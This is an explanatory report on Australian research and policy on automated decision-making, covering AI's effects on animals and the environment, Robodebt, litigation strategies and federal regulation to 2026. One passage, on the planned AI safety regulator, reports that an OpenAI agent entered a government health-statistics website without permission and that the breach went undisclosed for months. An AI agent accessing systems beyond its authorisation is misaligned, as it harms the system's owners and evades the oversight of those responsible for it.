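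Parker and Coghlan (2026), in *Governing AI's Impact on Nonhuman Animals*, set out what they want from the law. They are developing a legal framework with four aims:

- The law should recognise that animals have a legitimate interest in how people develop and use AI.
- AI risk assessments should include risks to animals.
- Developers and users should have to show responsibility and care for animals.
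- Permanent institutions should represent animals in decisions about AI.

Parker and Coghlan would pursue these aims through both AI law and existing rules, such as those on car safety and farm animal welfare. This is sensible, because a car-safety regulator could require tests with kangaroos without waiting for a general AI statute. The fourth aim will probably cause the most argument, because people on both sides could plausibly claim to speak for animals. Some conservationists support smart traps that recognise and poison feral animals to protect native species, while others think such killing is wrong.

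### Why estimates of AI's footprint differ

Regulators dealing with AI's harm to ecosystems need to know how much energy, water and material it uses. The University of Melbourne lists two 2025 papers by Parker on the subject. *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack* is about the dilemmas of estimating AI's environmental footprint. "Statactivism" means using statistics to challenge people in power, and the "stack" is the layers of technology that make up AI, from chips and data centres to apps.

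*Beyond AI as an environmental pharmakon* is about the carbon footprint of machine learning. The Greek word *pharmakon* means both remedy and poison, which fits the common view that AI damages the climate but can also help repair it. This view can lead people to subtract the benefits from the damage, even though better weather forecasts in one country do not refill a river in another.

Estimates differ mainly because researchers count different things. One may measure only the electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question, while another may add a share of the energy used to train the model, make the chips and build the data centre. The result also depends on the local electricity supply and cooling system, and on whether a company may subtract the renewable energy certificates it buys from its emissions. Outsiders often have to guess these details because companies do not publish them.

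Estimates of the water used per AI query differ widely. In *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, the Centre's Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) cited an estimate that 26 queries to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would evaporate about 500 millilitres of water in Australia, or roughly 19 millilitres each. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.26 millilitres, less than a seventieth as much. Newer chips and models explain some of the difference, but Google also left out the water used by power stations.

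A figure such as a bottle of water for every 26 questions is useful to campaigners because it is easy to remember, but it goes out of date quickly, and a company can respond with a smaller figure of its own. The resources used by one query are also a poor guide to the total. Microsoft's emissions had risen by about 30 per cent since 2020, largely because of its data centres, according to the company report that Weatherall and colleagues cited. An ecological regulator would care most about totals like this, and about how much water each data centre takes from its region.

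The submission also warned that the information and communications sector's share of global carbon emissions could grow from 1.4 per cent to 14 per cent or more by 2040. This comparison is weak because the two figures come from different sources, so some of the tenfold increase may reflect different methods of counting.

### What the Centre asked the Senate to do

Parker and Haines were among the submission's 16 authors, not all of whom necessarily support every recommendation. Its environmental chapter called on the government to treat environmental harm as part of AI safety, so that risk assessments would have to cover it. It also called for Australia to "encourage and promote if not mandate" standards for recording and reporting AI's environmental effects along the whole supply chain. A bank that uses AI could then get emissions data from its supplier for its own climate report.

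The chapter also called for a review of existing laws on planning, energy, carbon reporting and electronic waste. AI's effects are spread out, so one authority may approve a mine and another a data centre, while nobody assesses the AI system that relies on both.

The EU's AI Act, which Weatherall and colleagues presented as a model in their submission, is a fairly weak one. The Act names environmental protection among its goals, but its main provisions on reducing environmental harm encourage voluntary codes. Weatherall and colleagues argue that the Act also requires companies to consider the environment when they assess high-risk systems. That reading relies on the Act's general statement of its goals, because the article on risk assessment refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does require makers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, but mainly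 for regulators rather than the public. A 2024 US bill would have required the national standards agency to develop ways to measure AI's full environmental impact, but Congress did not pass it.

### The ecosystems project

Parker now co-leads a Centre project on these questions with Deborah Lupton and Michael Richardson of UNSW and Sarah Pink and Yolande Strengers of Monash. ADM+S's *ADM, Ecosystems and Multispecies Relationships* describes research on technologies including delivery drones, smart farming, smart garbage trucks and digital bioacoustics, the use of computers to record and analyse animal sounds. The researchers plan to involve the public through art as well as social science, and to pay particular attention to Australia's droughts, floods, fires and long distances.

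The main planned product is the ADM+Ecosystem Playbook, a set of tools for policymakers and organisations. It is meant to consider whether Australia should have environmental impact assessment for automated decision-making. This kind of assessment normally requires a developer to study the likely effects of a project, such as a dam or a mine, before the government decides whether to approve it.

Applying this to software would be difficult. A dam has one site, but a farm-management program may run in thousands of sheds, and its maker can change it after approval. Assessing every program would be impractical, so a law would probably need a threshold based on, for example, a system's energy use or the number of animals it controls. It would also need a rule for when an update requires a new assessment.

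The project's listed partner is the Consumer Policy Research Centre, and its listed collaborator is the consumer group CHOICE. Neither is an animal welfare or conservation body, although Parker and her co-authors want such groups to have a say in AI rules. Parker's papers on animals and on AI's footprint already cover part of the project's subject. Haines and Cellard are also members of the project. ADM+S still describes the project's playbook as forthcoming, and the Centre's grant ends in August 2027.

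## How the Centre argues automated decisions should be held to account, 2022 to 2026

Parker also co-leads the Regulatory Project, the Centre's current work on AI regulation as a whole, with Kimberlee Weatherall and Jake Goldenfein. It overlaps with Governing ADM Use but has a larger team, with 18 researchers, and pays more attention to law reform as it happens. The Centre describes 2024 to 2027 as a "critical period" for AI regulation (ADM+S, *The Regulatory Project*).

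The project's researchers study how governments and companies use automated systems, and how this affects legal ideas such as procedural fairness, which normally entitles people to a fair hearing before an official decides against them. They also examine whether new forms of regulation work, help other Centre projects work out what their findings mean for the law, and advise governments. The Centre wrote GenAI Concepts, a guide to technical, operational and regulatory terms for generative AI, with the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy and freedom of information regulator.

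The project's partners are the Commissioner's office, AlgorithmWatch (a German group that investigates automated systems), Cornell Tech in New York and the Consumer Policy Research Centre. Its collaborators include CHOICE, the Gradient Institute (which does research on AI safety) and, according to QUT, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. Unlike the Centre as a whole, the project lists no large technology company as a partner or collaborator.

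### What the Centre has asked for

Parker is an author of at least two of the Centre's submissions to government on data and AI. One, from 2022, was on the Online Privacy Bill, a draft law that would have raised penalties for privacy breaches and created a binding privacy code for social media companies, data brokers and other large platforms. Parliament raised the penalties later that year. The broader code never became law, although a 2024 Act requires a privacy code to protect children.

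The other is the May 2024 submission to the Senate, which also covered AI's environmental effects. Weatherall led the writing, and it includes a disclaimer that contributors may not share every view. The submission builds on the Centre's August 2023 response to a federal discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI", which listed gaps in existing law.

Weatherall and colleagues start from the problem that many organisations may share responsibility for one AI system. Suppose a medical clinic buys software that decides which patients to see first. A small company built the software using a much larger company's language model and a third company's health records. If the software sends an urgent patient to the back of the queue, the clinic cannot inspect the model, the small company did not train it, and the model's maker may never have heard of the clinic. The patient would struggle to prove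 whose mistake it was.

Weatherall and colleagues suggest courts could instead ask whether each organisation made reasonable choices about design, documentation, marketing and use. They also ask whether the law should count more companies as "manufacturers", and hold them liable for software updates that create defects. Australian consumer guarantees, the automatic promises that a product will work properly, probably apply to the company that sells an AI app but not to the company that supplies the model behind it.

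The Centre argues that courts usually act after the harm, for people who can afford to sue, while an automated system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before the first hearing. It therefore wants ex ante regulation, meaning rules that require developers and users to reduce risks before harm occurs and to keep checking afterwards. It also suggests collective enforcement for harms that are widespread but small. If software overcharged 200,000 customers by A$12 each, hardly anyone would sue alone, but a class action or a consumer group could claim for all of them.

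The Centre also wants independent researchers to have better access to platforms' data, so that they depend less on volunteers than the Ad Observatory does. Ex ante rules often rely on a company's assessment of its own risks, so they need outside checks as much as meta-regulation does.

The submission drew on overseas models. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets out steps that federal agencies must follow whatever technology they use. Weatherall and colleagues liked its simplicity but noted that it has few ways to forbid a harmful result. The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright and requires operators to reduce the risks of other uses to an "acceptable" level, but its drafting is very complicated. The EU also relies on technical standards bodies to fill in the details, and the Centre doubts that engineers on a standards committee should decide what risk is acceptable in policing.

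The submission described an international consensus in favour of risk-based rules. That was a reasonable reading in May 2024, but it is much less accurate now. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the American order the submission cited, and the EU has since weakened and delayed parts of its Act. The submission's legal argument does not depend on what other countries do, but its political argument was stronger when Australia seemed to be falling behind them.

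### Counting systems in New South Wales

A government cannot supervise automated systems it does not know it has. The Centre tested this with the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the state's public agencies. The Ombudsman had reported in 2021 on a system that Revenue NSW used to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts, sometimes leaving them with nothing.

The mapping project identified at least 270 systems in state and local government. Every state portfolio used ADM, so its use extended well beyond welfare and policing. Generative AI was still rare in 2023, but many agencies were interested in it, and some were considering adding predictions to decisions that already followed a fixed structure.

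The researchers also found that it was not always clear who in an agency knew about a system or was responsible for it. At some agencies, suppliers added AI features to software already in use. A rule requiring a risk assessment before purchase would not cover those features, because the agency may have bought the software years earlier.

The total is only a rough guide because, as Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to say where one ADM system ends and another begins. A payroll program with five automated checks could count as one system or five. The count also includes systems of very different importance and does not show how many made bad decisions. It supports the case for government registers of these systems more than the case for any particular limits on them.

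### How Robodebt got past the safeguards

Robodebt is the clearest Australian example of what the Centre wants to prevent. Centrelink's error was to treat a person's average income over the year as their actual income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while receiving benefits from January to June. Their earnings average A$1,000 over the 26 fortnights of the tax year, so the computer counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, and Centrelink demands money back.

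People with irregular work were the most likely to receive false debts, and they often had to find old payslips to disprove them. According to UTS (2026), half a million people were affected and the eventual cost to taxpayers was about A$2 billion.

In 2017 Terry Carney, now a researcher on the Regulatory Project, was a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Centrelink's decisions. Carney ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. A challenge to the rulings might have led to a public test of the whole scheme, but Centrelink did not bring one and continued to send notices to everyone else.

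In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) point out that news reports, a Commonwealth Ombudsman's report and a Senate committee report did not stop the scheme either. They credit the threat of legal liability with stopping it. In a class action settlement, the government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw debt notices worth more than A$1 billion.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, a year before it settled the class action. That month it also conceded a separate case that Deanna Amato had brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. This supports Fraser and Stardust's general point about litigation, but Amato's case deserves some of the credit they give to the class action. The government did not agree to pay a further A$475 million in compensation until September 2025, about a decade after the scheme began.

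Robodebt fits the Centre's argument about late, individual remedies very well, but its argument about supply chains less well, because the agency that designed the scheme and the agency that supplied the tax data were both part of the federal government. Robodebt also shows why a law limited to AI would be too narrow, because the computer was doing simple arithmetic.

A test on a few casual workers would have exposed the error before launch. But the royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that cast doubt on the plan. An agency that ignores its own lawyers could also ignore its own risk assessment, so an ex ante duty to assess risks would have needed an outside body with the power to see the assessment and stop the scheme.

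The royal commission similarly recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear ways to seek review, plain explanations, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### What litigation can and cannot do

Fraser and Stardust, both Centre researchers at QUT, wanted to know why Australia had seen so few successful cases about ADM. They interviewed 20 barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates for about an hour each. They found the first participants through their own networks, then asked them to suggest others. Their study is a good source of legal tactics, but it cannot measure how often they work.

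Min Guo, a barrister who represented the Robodebt claimants, described the work as "retrofitting" old laws to new problems. Europe has more direct tools. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, on human rights grounds. Australia has no national charter of rights, so one litigator relied on property law to stop the government from taking phones from people in immigration detention.

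Lawyers also choose claims that can recover their costs. Negligence is attractive because it can lead to damages and does not require proof of intent. Several participants were pessimistic about discrimination law, although it seems a more natural fit for biased software, because awards are small and the law largely assumes a prejudiced person. A program may instead treat people unfairly because of patterns in their data that nobody chose and that do not neatly match race or sex.

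Progress through the courts is slow and uncertain. Michael Rivette, a senior barrister, spent 14 years helping to extend the law on breach of confidence so that people could win damages for distress after a loss of privacy. The Robodebt class action ended in a settlement, so it set no binding rule for the next scheme. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to settle a tax bill. The Federal Court held that the letter was not a legal decision because no official had reached a conclusion. Fraser and Stardust say the judgment confused the law more than it clarified it.

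A regulator did better in 2020, when Australia's consumer watchdog successfully sued the travel site Trivago over misleading claims about how its algorithm ranked hotels. Existing law worked there because the regulator could compare Trivago's public claims with what the software did, whereas Robodebt's victims had only a debt notice and no such claims to test.

Even a lost case can be useful. A Melbourne abortion clinic sued the city council for not preventing harassment outside the clinic, and lost. After that, politicians could no longer tell the clinic that the council was already responsible, which helped the campaign for a new law on safe access zones.

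Most participants saw litigation as one tool among several. David Lindsay, a law professor at UTS, would rather prevent harm than sue over it. Carney pointed out that courts can ask whether a government decision was lawful but not whether it was the best one. Fraser and Stardust conclude that public interest cases need more transparency about automated systems, more funding, and stronger networks between lawyers and affected communities. They also support new regulation, but think people harmed now need something they can use in the meantime.

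### From mandatory guardrails to existing law

For a while, the federal government seemed to agree with the Centre. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the industry department told the Senate inquiry that the government had acknowledged existing laws were not sufficient to deal with AI's risks. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight, a way for people to challenge outcomes, and a duty to share information along the supply chain. The guardrails were close to several of the Centre's requests, but they would probably not have covered simple arithmetic like Robodebt's.

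The Senate committee backed a dedicated law for high-risk AI in November 2024, but the proposal stalled at the beginning of 2025, according to Fraser and Stardust. The government dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act that year, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, and its formal response to the Senate in April 2026 repeated this position (Australian Government, 2026). The government also set aside A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and advises regulators but is not a regulator itself.

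In *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, the Australian Government makes its case for relying on existing law. Most of the relevant laws are technology-neutral, so a company that misleads customers breaks the law whether it uses a leaflet or a chatbot. Regulators already know their fields, and government can fix particular gaps quickly without defining "AI" in a statute that may soon be out of date. A Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for others. The prime minister added in a July speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese 2026), that trying to legislate for every risk could drive investment away.

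This is a strong argument against writing a separate AI version of every law, which the Centre does not propose. The Centre also wants governments to update existing laws, but it argues that those laws have specific gaps. Weatherall and colleagues observed that overseas regulators had often acted against AI companies under privacy and consumer rights that Australia lacks, and that proposals to add those rights had moved very slowly. The Treasury finding does not remove the difficulty either. A customer may have the same rights against the seller of an AI app as against the seller of a toaster, but the app's seller may be unable to repair a model that belongs to someone else.

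Australians may gain some of the missing privacy rights. In August, the Australian Government's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) announced a draft law that would require companies to handle personal information in a "fair and reasonable" way, whatever customers had agreed to in the small print. This test would shift some of the burden from customers to companies, as the Centre wants.

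The government has also moved away from relying on existing law alone. In July 2026 it announced Australian Standards for AI, which it expects to put into law in early 2027. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* describes them mainly as rules for large data centres, including duties to pay for new power supply and use water efficiently. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, saw the government as choosing softer standards over mandatory guardrails. The Centre republished the article, but Matulionyte works at Macquarie University and was not speaking for the Centre.

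That description soon needed updating, because on 10 November the government said it would create an AI safety regulator to enforce legal standards for companies that make the most advanced models (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). In June an OpenAI agent had entered a government website for health statistics without permission, and the company did not tell the government until September. It was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, which casts some doubt on the view that existing laws are enough. Under the new standards, companies would have to manage serious risks and report incidents quickly or face fines.

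These duties would apply before any harm occurred, and they would bind the model makers that consumer guarantees probably don't cover. But they would apply only to the most advanced AI. Ordinary law would still govern a bank's credit score or a welfare agency's debt calculator.

### Rules for government's own decisions

New privacy duties on automated decision-making are due to start on 10 December 2026, under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. They will apply to federal agencies and most larger businesses. If a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something closely related to making it, the organisation's privacy policy will have to describe the kinds of information and decisions involved.

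The new privacy policies are a modest step towards transparency. An agency still does not have to tell a person that a computer made a particular decision, or how. The Senate committee cited an estimate that Australians would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter. A sentence about matching tax records in Centrelink's policy would not have helped someone with a false debt work out what had gone wrong. The policies may be more useful to journalists and researchers looking for systems to investigate.

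The Senate committee had recommended in its *Final report* that the government carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals on ADM. According to the summary by APO, a library of policy documents, these included a right to request information about how automated decisions are made. The government did not include that right among the main measures it announced for the August privacy draft.

Automation has spread in government services. In June, UTS criticised a bill that would allow automated decisions, with few safeguards, in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support. On 20 July, the date given in Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government promised a framework to "better regulate" automated decision-making in federal agencies. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the Attorney-General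 in charge of the framework but gives no deadline and does not say whether it will be a law.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *ADM Bill 2026* (2026), it would require disclosure of where agencies use ADM, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists risk assessments before an agency automates, a public register of systems, and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The bill would apply to automation generally, not only to AI, so it could cover another scheme like Robodebt.

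The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing, although the government had already consulted in 2024 and early 2025. Waiting could be justified if it produced clearer definitions, because a federal register would immediately face the same counting problems as the New South Wales mapping.
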